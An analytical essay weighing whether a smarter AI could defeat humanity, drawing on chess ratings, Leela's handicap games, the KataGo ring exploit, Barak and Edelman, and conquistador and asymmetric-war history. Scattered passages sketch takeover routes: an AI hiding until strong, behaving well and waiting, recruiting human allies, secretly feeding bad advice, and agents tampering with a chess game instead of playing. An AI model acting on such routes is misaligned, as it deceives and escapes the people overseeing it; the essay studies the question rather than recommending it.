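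Suppose a perfect player never turns a draw into a loss, but picks at random among the moves that keep the draw. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, Stockfish could never beat this player. Stockfish would probably still score better against grandmasters, because it creates difficult positions for them, while the perfect player often ends up in positions that are harmless to its opponent or even unpleasant for itself. Which of the two gets the higher rating would depend on the other players in the pool.

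The objection seems right, and the Go attacker illustrates it. KataGo would choose the better move in nearly every position, so nearly all of Tessa's arrows would point to it. The attacker wins by steering the game into the few positions where KataGo chooses worse moves. But apriiori agrees that ratings work most of the time and that an AI could in principle beat humanity easily. Exceptions like the Go attacker are hard to find, so someone who knows only the ratings should still bet on a much higher-rated player.

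### Is a slight edge enough?

A 2026 essay, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, argues that to win, an AI would only need to make slightly better decisions, more consistently, than any group of humans opposing it. Its reasoning is that serious competitors improve mainly by eliminating exploitable mistakes, so in hard competition a more reliable player leaves a weaker one almost nothing to exploit.

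The essay uses the example of Dota 2, a video game played between two teams of five. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has 2,000 to 2,500. The essay supposes that a player with 1,500 extra points raises their team's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The very best players are about eight such steps above average, and multiplying the odds gives 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. The essay suggests that the true odds are even higher, because the best players have so few weaknesses.

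This is the same extrapolation that produces the 1 in 1.3 million figure in chess. Eight steps are a large advantage. With a gap of one step, the weaker team wins a quarter of its games.

The general idea is better than the example, because small advantages do add up over many decisions. Suppose a contest consists of 10,000 equally important, independent decisions, and one side has a 51% chance of coming out ahead on each. That side has about a 98% chance of winning more of them than its opponent. With 100 decisions, the chance is only about 54%. A slight edge is therefore enough only if there are many decisions and no single one can determine the outcome. One decision can determine the outcome of a war, or of a game against KataGo, which may be far ahead for 200 moves and then have its ring of stones captured.

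The ring trick also casts doubt on the claim that competition removes exploitable weaknesses. It still worked on KataGo after the program had played an enormous number of games against itself, because competition removes only the weaknesses that existing opponents can find.

The essay can also reach its conclusion by defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. An AI with more of this ability than all humans together would then get its way by definition. But nobody could know that an AI was more intelligent in this sense until it had won.

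### No ratings for AI and humanity

Nobody can compute the two ratings that the Elo formula needs, because there are no past contests between AI and humanity. Humanity has never acted as a single player against anyone. There is also no chain of intermediate opponents through which to compare the two, as there is between an amateur and Stockfish.

Researchers can still have AIs compete with people at particular tasks, such as programming or negotiation, and compute ratings from the results. Each rating would apply only to that task and that pool of competitors. Researchers could also stage simulated takeovers with teams of human defenders, but the result would depend on what the designers allowed each side to do. KataGo's record also shows how much a result can depend on an opponent that nobody thought to include.

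## How large a head start makes up for weaker play?

Chess ratings predict the results of games that start with equal pieces. A struggle between humans and an AI would probably start with the humans owning nearly all the resources, so the argument from strength also depends on how big a head start superior skill can overcome. Chess players have an old way to measure this, a handicap called "odds", in which the stronger of two badly mismatched players removes some of their own pieces before the first move.

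Players measure a handicap in points. A pawn counts as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal tried to find the handicap at which an ordinary player could beat an engine. titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. This is the same rating gap that gave an amateur 1 chance in 1.3 million in an even game. Stockfish ran at the highest level on Lichess, a free chess website, with one second to calculate each move.

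| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points | What happened | titotal's estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 9 wins in 10 games | 90% |
| Two bishops | 6 | loss, win, loss, win | 50% |
| Rook | 5 | first draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | 2% |
| Knight | 3 | lost every game | – |

titotal avoided risky tactics, left no piece undefended and traded pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, the human starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If the players trade off all their bishops and knights, each side loses 12 points and the human has 27 against 18, or 50% more. Trades also make the game simpler, because an engine needs pieces to set traps. Stockfish still won an occasional piece with a trap, but it ran out of material before it could catch up.

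The rook handicap was much harder than the two-bishop handicap, although they differ by only one point. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so titotal played the opening against Stockfish on practically equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, titotal had lost most of the advantage.

The samples are small, so two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and nine wins in ten with any rate above about 55%. But the difference between the queen and rook results is too large to be luck. When titotal gave Stockfish more time to think, the side with the extra queen still won easily.

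Scoring 90% against a 3549-rated opponent means playing at an Elo level of 3930, so the queen was worth about 2,800 points to titotal. The same head start is worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster with long experience of handicap games, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so an extra one doesn't help them for long. As a child, titotal regularly lost to their father, a strong player, even when he played without his queen.

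### The reply to Robert Miles

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was little point in going into the details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal objects that the same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish could beat an amateur without its queen, and it couldn't. If humans discovered a hostile AI early, it might be in a similar position, still relying on them for electricity and servers while the world's armies combined against it. titotal adds that a weaker AI under human control, with more resources behind it, might defeat a cleverer one.

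I think this is a good objection to the usual version of the argument from strength, which leaves out what each side starts with.

Some readers were unconvinced. One replied that noticing a hostile AI early is itself a contest of wits, and that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. In chess terms, the AI would decline to play until it had its queen back. Another pointed out that computer opponents in strategy games often get large resource bonuses at higher difficulty levels, and that good human players beat them anyway.

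Another problem is that the experiment was meant to show how much skill a queen can offset, but Stockfish isn't especially skilled at playing without one. titotal partly suspected this, and said that a grandmaster might do better than the engine at rook handicap by choosing traps that a particular human would fall for.

### Playing for mistakes

Stockfish chooses its moves assuming that its opponent will find the best reply. This works well in an even game. But an engine that is a queen down loses against best play whatever it does, so the assumption gives it little reason to prefer a move that is hard to answer.

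Suppose a chess engine in a losing position can choose between two moves. The first prolongs the game, but its human opponent still wins 95% of the time. The second sets a trap. The human finds the right reply and wins at once 70% of the time, and otherwise the engine wins. An engine that assumes the human will find the right reply will choose the first move and win 5% of its games, when the trap would have won it 30%.

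*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between play that can't be exploited and play that exploits an opponent. If you choose at random, nobody can exploit you, but you will only break even against someone who always plays rock. You do better by playing paper more often, but then an opponent who notices can switch to scissors. Leela's handicap versions take that kind of risk. They retreat from trades even when this makes their position worse, and they steer towards pawn structures that humans have rarely seen.

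Traps of this kind can work on very good players. In the forum discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) defended a move that allowed a forced checkmate over one that only gave up a rook. Losing the rook would have been like resigning, but the checkmate required a brilliant sacrifice that even a grandmaster might not look for.

To get Leela to play this way, its developers first adjusted a setting called "contempt", which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. That helped, but the neural network had learned from normal games and misjudged positions with pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board.

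Volunteers then trained new networks for handicap play by having Leela play without a piece against networks that imitate humans, such as Maia. The two sides never swapped colours, so the new network learned handicap play for one colour and human play, including typical human mistakes, for the other. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, rather than the millions that starting from scratch would have taken.

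The last big change was to the search. Leela normally explores possible continuations one position at a time and spends more effort on moves that are turning out well for the side playing them. The longer it searches, the better the replies it predicts from its opponent. When Leela is a queen down, every trap it can set has an answer. A long search finds that answer, so Leela would reject the traps most likely to work against an opponent who might miss it.

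Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by limiting how well the simulated opponent plays in Leela's search. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes each reply's share of the visits and from then on picks replies at random in those proportions. If the limit is 40 visits, and 30 went to a natural-looking capture and 10 to the correct retreat, the simulated opponent will keep choosing the capture three times out of four, even if further search shows that it loses. This opponent is rather like RandomBlue, since it draws its moves from a forecast.

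Joshi tested both kinds of search without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Longer searches eventually made Leela play worse with the ordinary search method, but they kept improving its play with the new one, and its handicap versions gained about 150 Elo points against humans online. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thinks the new method also causes Leela's occasional one-move blunders, because it gives the simulated opponent only 40 visits and a real opponent sometimes sees more.

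Besides exploiting human weaknesses, the handicap versions avoid trades, which helps against any opponent for the same reason that making trades helped titotal. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. He says the handicap versions also do better than normal engines when the opponent is another engine, though by a smaller margin than against bots trained on human games.

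### Results against strong players

In March 2024, Leela played the grandmaster David Navara without a knight and lost 7–3, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. By November, with a new specialised network, it had won 14 games, drawn 2 and lost 2 against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares this with the previous best engine, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters at the same handicap.

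In May 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, whom The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes as the world number two, played 16 blitz games against LeelaKnightOdds with an extra knight. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. He won the first game, drew two and lost the other 13, for a score of 2 points out of 16. Other players from the world's top 50 had done worse. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that they had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a single win.

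Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook. He played that match a few weeks later at the same speed and lost 9.5–4.5 (two wins, five draws and seven losses), even though he moved first in eight of the 14 games. By the Elo formula, having an extra rook instead of an extra knight improved his results by only about 200 points.

The queen handicap is the one that titotal found easy. In early 2024, before the specialised networks, Leela without its queen played at about 1800 on Lichess in rapid games (at least ten minutes or so per player), according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. In March 2025, Kaufman reviewed the rapid games since the latest upgrade and put the break-even point, the rating at which a human should score 50%, at about 2520, roughly 700 points above Leela's level a year earlier. He wrote in Restrepo's thread (2025)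 that this corresponds to about 2355 on the international federation's scale.

titotal has a Lichess rapid rating of 1600. If the Elo formula holds at this handicap, titotal's expected score with an extra queen would be about 0.5% against the 2025 version of Leela, compared with about 90% against Stockfish. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, since the formula is being stretched and titotal doesn't mention playing against a clock. But the size of the drop shows how much the original result depended on the choice of engine.

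The break-even point is higher in blitz. In March and April 2025 it was a Lichess rating of 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when Leela had Black. The network had trained only as White, which may explain part of the gap. The International Master Levy Rozman beat Leela 3–2 with an extra queen, while Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five, lost 3–1 in July 2025. Ehlvest attributed his loss to moving too fast, according to Restrepo's thread.

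In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human played without a knight. At first, players had three minutes each with no extra time per move, or a roughly equivalent limit. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added one second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, lost on his first day but won the prize with an overall score of 20–14. The only other player to come close was the International Master Felix Xie, who scored 25–32. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) then announced a second challenge, in which Leela would play without either knight. Kaufman expected that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

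### Why more time helps the human

A human with an extra rook is winning from the first move. They can win without a brilliant plan if they have enough time to examine each move for danger. The chess engine Leela wins by making the danger hard to spot, but more time on the clock makes it easier for the human to find.

In January 2025, the former US champion Joel Benjamin, aged 60 and rated 2473, played eight games against Leela, starting each one a knight ahead. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved instantly. He won the match 4.5–3.5. In his two wins he kept the position closed, with the pawns locked together, which left Leela little room for tricks. Leela's search improved the next month, so the match can't be compared directly with Nakamura's. Still, Benjamin won while much higher-rated players were losing heavily in blitz.

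The best evidence on slow games comes from Jerusalem, where 19 players played Leela on 29 November 2025. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money for wins and draws. Leela played 31 of the games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. A player rated 2321 would be expected to score the same. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

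The humans had to play extremely well to win. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage based on an engine's assessment of their moves. Nobody won with less than 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage little by little until one serious mistake by the human made the game close.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares this result with 59 earlier games, mostly blitz, in which Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and performed like a player rated 2909. The difference is nearly 600 points, somewhat more than the 500 that people usually assume between human blitz and slow play.

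I suspect 600 is a little too high. Leela's performance in Jerusalem rose to 2417 against titled players, because it tends to allow early draws and weaker opponents are happy to take them. With that figure, the gap is about 490. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook handicap were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. If these players were, Leela's true level in slow games was higher and the gap was even smaller. Either way, the effect of time is large, since a 500-point advantage gives an expected score of about 95%.

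Even an extra second per move can matter. In the queen-for-knight challenge, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second gave the winner over a minute more in a three-minute game. Leela's performance was more than 100 points lower with the extra second, though some of that drop may reflect its opponents' earlier practice.

### How reliable are the numbers?

Most of these games took place online with no prize, and the humans chose when to play, which handicap to take and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs games from the version of Leela that plays without two or more pieces, suggests that these conditions make Leela look stronger than it is. Once people are winning regularly, they get bored or move on to a harder handicap, while people who are losing keep trying. Leela also moves quickly, and its opponents tend to copy its pace and play worse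 than usual. A reader added that people resign more readily than in ordinary games, because nothing is at stake and a rematch is always available.

Nakamura probably did this too. Kaufman thinks that Nakamura gave up some games early because he only wanted a second win, and that he might have scored 3 out of 16 if he had fought for every draw. Nakamura was also talking to viewers and hadn't prepared any openings.

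Some of the samples are tiny. Ehlvest played four games. In Jerusalem, Leela played five games without two knights and had a performance rating of 1743, which the organisers considered too low. Even for Leela's 31 games without a rook, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 2220 to 2460 for its performance rating. In the LeelaPieceOdds data, one user who played over a thousand games causes a spike in one of the graphs.

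Lack of practice can bias the results in the other direction, because first attempts may underestimate what a human can do after learning an unusual opponent's habits. Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against Leela without its queen had helped him win the prize. Another player, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost his first few games at queen handicap but gradually worked out how to win, and finished with a score above 50% after some 70 games.

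Kaufman also helps to run and tune the bots, and many of the estimates are his, but the main results don't depend on his judgment because the games are public. The Jerusalem tournament and the 2026 challenge also offered prize money, and they avoid the worst problems with casual games. In both, Leela still overcame handicaps that most people would have thought decisive. Kaufman expects its level to fall by several hundred points in slow games, however. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, explains that he used blitz partly because titled players won't play long games for a small prize, and because cheating is harder to detect in long games.

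### Some handicap is always enough

titotal was right that skill can't overcome every disadvantage. Joshi's search and the new networks moved the break-even point, but there still is one. One commenter on the LeelaPieceOdds data had played only about 15 normal games of chess in their life. Against Leela without its bishops and knights, a 12-point handicap, they managed a stalemate and eventually a win after nine or so attempts. They did it by trading pieces, as titotal had. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, they could check every threat before moving.

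But people badly underestimated how large a head start a weaker player needs. One forum member, rated about 1400, had always thought that an extra queen would be enough "to win against god", and then lost every game to Leela with 15 minutes on the clock. Nakamura thought that a rook would make much more difference than it did. A reader of titotal's post in the year it appeared could reasonably have concluded that an amateur with an extra queen beats any engine, but engineers later built a program that was good at playing from behind.

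All of these mistakes overestimated how much the extra piece would help. People judged it by what a strong player could do with it, and underestimated how often a human under pressure would waste it. They may still be overestimating it. Leela's training used a model of human players in general, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a version that studied a particular opponent's past games could better predict that person's errors.

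This makes early tests of an AI's ability to take over less reassuring. An AI may fail to overcome a disadvantage because it wasn't trained for that situation, just as Stockfish wasn't trained to play without a queen. But Leela needed hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitation humans to improve. An AI could learn a lot about people from their writing, but it is less clear how it would practise taking over the world.

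Nobody knows what advantage over an AI would be equivalent to an extra queen in chess. Even in chess, the usual point values are a poor guide to handicaps. Kaufman now thinks that a rook is worth about four pawns and a queen about eight at the start of the game, because the familiar values of five and nine come from endgames. The effect of a handicap also depends on the players' ratings, the clock and who has White. titotal accepts that humanity would need far more than a 30% advantage in numbers, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered, and that secrets and new technology would favour the cleverer side. Armies, factories and power stations might be worth several queens to humanity, or they might be of little use, like titotal's extra rook, which stayed in the corner while Stockfish won.

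## What changes when a contest has no fixed rules?

Even when a chess player gives up a queen, the other rules of chess still apply. Anyone who compares an AI takeover to a chess game carries over at least seven of them. There are two players, who take turns and can both see the whole board. The pieces and their moves never change, and an ordinary game always starts from the same position. Players can practise as much as they like beforehand, but nobody may help them during the game.

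A struggle over the world needn't have any of these features. Some of them protect the weaker player, so removing those would help the stronger mind, but removing others would help the weaker side.

### The rules one at a time

A takeover attempt could involve dozens of governments, several AI companies and other AIs. With more than two players, the weaker ones can combine against the strongest, or the strongest can set the others against one another. Games provide little evidence about which would happen. The poker program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026), but poker players aren't allowed to collude, so the professionals couldn't join forces against it.

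The evidence about hidden information is better. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated between 1450 and 2006, and then beat the top-ranked player 16–4.

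A score of 80% corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo points, much less than the 700 or so between Stockfish and a leading grandmaster at ordinary chess. Stockfish's many more years of development may explain part of the difference, but hidden information also adds luck. Good players have to vary their moves unpredictably, and Zhang and Sandholm note that even a perfect player would occasionally lose to someone moving at random. In a real conflict, humans might not know what an AI was planning, and the AI might not know which of its opportunities were traps. Hidden information could help either side, but it makes the stronger side less certain to win.

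Taking turns protects slower players by preventing a faster opponent from making extra moves. In the online strategy game Generals.io, both sides move at once, every half second, and each sees only the area around its own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Generals.io still gives both sides the same number of moves. Outside the game, an AI that thought a hundred times faster than people could also act more often, at least when it only had to send messages or run programs. Removing turns therefore helps the faster side, presumably the AI.

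The rules of chess limit which moves a player can make. Without fixed rules, the advantage goes to the side that is better at finding new moves, which should be the more intelligent side. AI agents told to beat a chess engine have sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing. But humans would also have moves that chess doesn't allow, such as cutting off the AI's power.

Because the conflict has no fixed start, it could begin while humans still own nearly everything, which would be a large material handicap for the AI. But the AI would benefit if it could wait until it was stronger.

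Unlimited practice is easy to overlook because it happens before the game. Straka and colleagues trained their program for seven days on four graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. Their simulator can play over 40 million turns a second on a single chip. But an untrained program on a full-size map almost never captured the enemy base, so it had almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore started with the bases only 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart as the program improved.

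Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* points out that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. It also explains why long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a 50-step plan succeeds about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰). An AI could practise only parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, and humans couldn't rehearse a full-scale defence against the real AI either. The lack of practice probably hurts the AI more if its skill comes from practice, as KataGo's and Leela's did.

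### Humans with AI tools

A chess player who consults an engine during a game is cheating. If the rules allowed it, the amateur who had 1 chance in 1.3 million against Stockfish could use a second copy of Stockfish to choose every move and score 50%.

Barak and Edelman think people would have this kind of help against a hostile AI. They distinguish AIs with short-term goals from AIs with long-term goals, which a takeover would require. An AI with short-term goals might write software or design a bridge, and people can judge the result itself. An AI with long-term goals might try to make a company as valuable as possible over ten years, and nobody could be sure its strategy was good until the ten years were over.

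Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone could build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that its human opponents would have AI systems working as engineers, security experts and advisers. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, and the other run entirely by AI. To take over, the hostile AI would have to be much stronger than humans with AI help, which is harder than being much stronger than humans alone.

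They give two main reasons to doubt that it would be. One is that extra intelligence may add little to long-range plans, because distant events are hard to predict. The other is that people may be able to take the useful parts out of an AI with long-term goals and use them for short-term tasks. Stockfish has similarly benefited from ideas in AlphaZero. Better tools could also remove some of the hostile AI's options in advance, for example by helping programmers prove mathematically that important software is secure.

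If our amateur copies every move from an engine 100 Elo points weaker than Stockfish, the amateur's expected score against Stockfish is 36%. With an engine 400 points weaker, it falls to 9%, and with one 800 points weaker, to 1%. These scores depend on the gap between the two engines, whatever the amateur's own rating. By analogy, people's chances against a hostile AI would depend on the gap between it and the best AI they can still trust.

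Nobody knows how large the gap between the attacking AI and the defenders' tools would be. The tools might be nearly as capable as the attacker if AI improves gradually and many organisations have similar systems, but they might be almost no help if one system quickly improves far beyond the rest.

The tools also have to be reliable. If an engine secretly gives the amateur one losing move in every hundred, the amateur has a 33% chance of getting at least one in a 40-move game. A human who could spot all the bad moves would hardly need the engine. Barak and Edelman answer that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. This answer works well for mathematical proofs but less well for strategy. They themselves describe a queen sacrifice whose only justification might be an enormous tree of possible replies.

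They also argue that training an AI on short tasks doesn't normally give it long-term goals. GPT-3, a leading language model when they wrote, learned to predict the next word. A model with the goal of making its predictions as accurate as possible over a whole page could fill the page with the word "blah", because after ten or so repetitions the next one is very easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this. But it was trained on one word at a time, so the example is less reassuring about tools trained to carry out long projects. Barak and Edelman also concede that even short-term training could produce long-term goals by accident.

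The history of human-engine chess teams supports one part of Barak and Edelman's argument and undermines another. In the 1990s and 2000s, humans working with engines consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would now contribute nothing. Such a team is still as strong as its engine, so humans can be well defended without being good strategists, but only if they follow advice they can't evaluate. If superior long-range strategy turned out to matter, humans could keep up only by letting their AIs plan for them, and those AIs would no longer be the limited tools Barak and Edelman had in mind.

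### Moves that the weaker side doesn't know exist

The opposite objection to the chess comparison is that it understates the human disadvantage. An amateur who loses to Stockfish has at least seen every move and knows what each piece can do. In the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. For a novice, Stockfish is uncontainable on the chessboard but not in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board. An AI that was uncontainable in the wider world could use strategies its human opponents had never considered.

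Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which the agent knows facts that we don't, and we couldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand the idea of running cold river water over the walls. They couldn't tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would work, because they wouldn't know that compressing a gas heats it, and that if the gas loses this heat outdoors and then expands, it ends up colder than it started.

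The real world is a rich domain, so it may well contain moves of this kind. Several of the moves that chess rules out would also tend to favour a better strategist. Chess players always know they are playing, but humans might not notice a conflict with an AI until it was nearly over. An AI might also use money, threats or good arguments to persuade people, even generals, to change sides, which a rook can't do. And it might develop technology that its opponents hadn't thought of.

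Barak and Edelman are sceptical about persuasion. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy or a dog out of a bone knows that superior intelligence has its limits. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that an AI could persuade anyone of anything, but it has less force if the AI looks for the few people who already have a reason to help it.

More generally, being unable to list an opponent's moves doesn't mean that one of them wins. An eleventh-century sceptic who said that no machine could cool a house or run for ever without fuel would have been wrong about the first and right about the second, but couldn't have known which was possible. Uncontainability is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have blocked every route to takeover, but it gives us little evidence of how likely the unknown routes are to work.

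Surprising behaviour doesn't prove greater ability either, as the attacker that beat KataGo shows. A rich domain also leaves more room for blind spots in the AI's own knowledge. An AI that has learned about the world from a vast amount of text might still misjudge a situation nobody has written about.

### Physical bottlenecks

Even if someone in the eleventh century had understood the drawing of the air conditioner, they couldn't have built one. They would have needed a compressor, airtight tubing, a suitable gas and a source of power, as well as the tools to make all of these. Chess has no such gap between knowing a winning move and being able to play it, because moving a piece takes no resources.

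Experiments are one source of delay. Suppose a team of engineers would need ten years to develop a new weapon, one for thinking and nine for testing and building. An AI that did the thinking instantly would still need nine years. If it could also predict most of the test results, and this cut the testing and building by two thirds, the project would take three years. How much an AI can speed up a project therefore depends on how many of the project's questions it can answer from existing knowledge, and this differs a great deal between fields. Breaking into a computer system may require no physical experiments, while a new drug has to be tested in living cells, which take time to grow.

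Manufacturing takes time too. A better drone design is no use without a factory, materials, and people or robots to do the work. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI can't keep improving itself just by rewriting its code if its ability depends mainly on how much data and computing power it has. It would eventually need more chips, which someone has to make, install and supply with electricity.

This dependence gives humans some protection. An AI that disabled the people running the power stations would soon lose its own power, unless it had robots or willing humans to replace them. But the protection is mostly temporary, because people who trusted an AI or were making money from it might build the power stations and robots themselves. The AI would then only need to behave well and wait, though a longer wait would give people more time to find out what it was planning.

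Daniel Kokotajlo, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, suggests that an AI might also be able to take over without any new physical technology. Better software for military drones, missile defences, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough. He bases this partly on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century, when small groups with little support from home took control of regions with far more people.

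### Three conquests

Kokotajlo argued against the assumption that an AI with few resources would need godlike technology to overcome everyone else. His first example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage and later fought his way out of the city with heavy losses. He conquered the city two years after landing.

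Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532. He told the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and took him hostage. The Spanish then ruled through puppets while they put down rebellions, and had complete control by 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. His opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did.

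The starting numbers make these victories look more lopsided than they were. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. His army was only about 1% Spanish and may have been as large as the Aztec one. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. An attacker can therefore start with a small force and never has to fight everyone at once.

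Cortés's example is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. It also partly answers Barak and Edelman's doubts about persuasion, since Cortés needed to find allies among the Aztecs' enemies rather than talk the Aztecs into surrendering. An AI might similarly side with some humans against others and end up in charge of both.

Several readers thought Kokotajlo had underestimated disease. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of Mexico, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled the capital, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. He also pointed out that plague played no part in Afonso's success, but Afonso was trying to hold ports, a much smaller task than ruling an empire. Disease could still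 explain much of the victories of Cortés and Pizarro, the two that most resemble a takeover.

Selection bias is another problem, because a search for successful conquerors is likely to find some. Kokotajlo thought of Cortés and Pizarro first, predicted a third case from the same period, and found Afonso by searching. When someone asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way.

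The conquests also don't show what intelligence can do, because there is no reason to think the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. Kokotajlo attributes their success to a moderate lead in technology and to better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, but he thinks the strategic advantage came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for over a century, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

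An AI attempting its first takeover wouldn't have that sort of experience. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it, which is plausible, since an AI could study every conquest on record. But the conquistadors' success isn't evidence that intelligence can make up for a lack of experience.

### Wars that the stronger side lost

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft took a more systematic approach in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), examining 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much more powerful. He measured power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful countries usually have commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. The stronger side won 71.5% of these wars, but its success rate fell over time.

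| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The Vietnam War shows how large the imbalance could be. In 1965, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States was about 50 times as powerful, even after halving the American total.

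Arreguín-Toft thinks the result of a war depends largely on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's forces, and an indirect one tries to break the enemy's will, for example through guerrilla warfare. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), he reports that the stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63% of the wars, and the wars lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7.

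This explains only part of the decline. In the article, the two sides used opposite approaches in 5.9% of wars in the first half of the nineteenth century and 22.2% after 1950. If the weaker side always won 63% of such wars and 24% of the others, its overall success rate should have risen from about 26% to 33%. In the book's data, it rose from 12% to 51%. Something else must have changed, and Arreguín-Toft discusses several candidates, including the spread of modern weapons and the rise of nationalism.

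These figures don't clearly favour either side in a conflict with an AI. At first, the AI would be the weaker side by his measure, since it would have no population or army. Humans would have a huge material advantage, but the record shows that such an advantage doesn't guarantee victory. However, the weaker side in these wars often won by outlasting an opponent that could give up and go home, as the United States did in Vietnam. The 2001 article also counts stalemates as losses for the stronger side. An AI trying to control the world would have to do more than wear people down, and humans would have nowhere to withdraw to.

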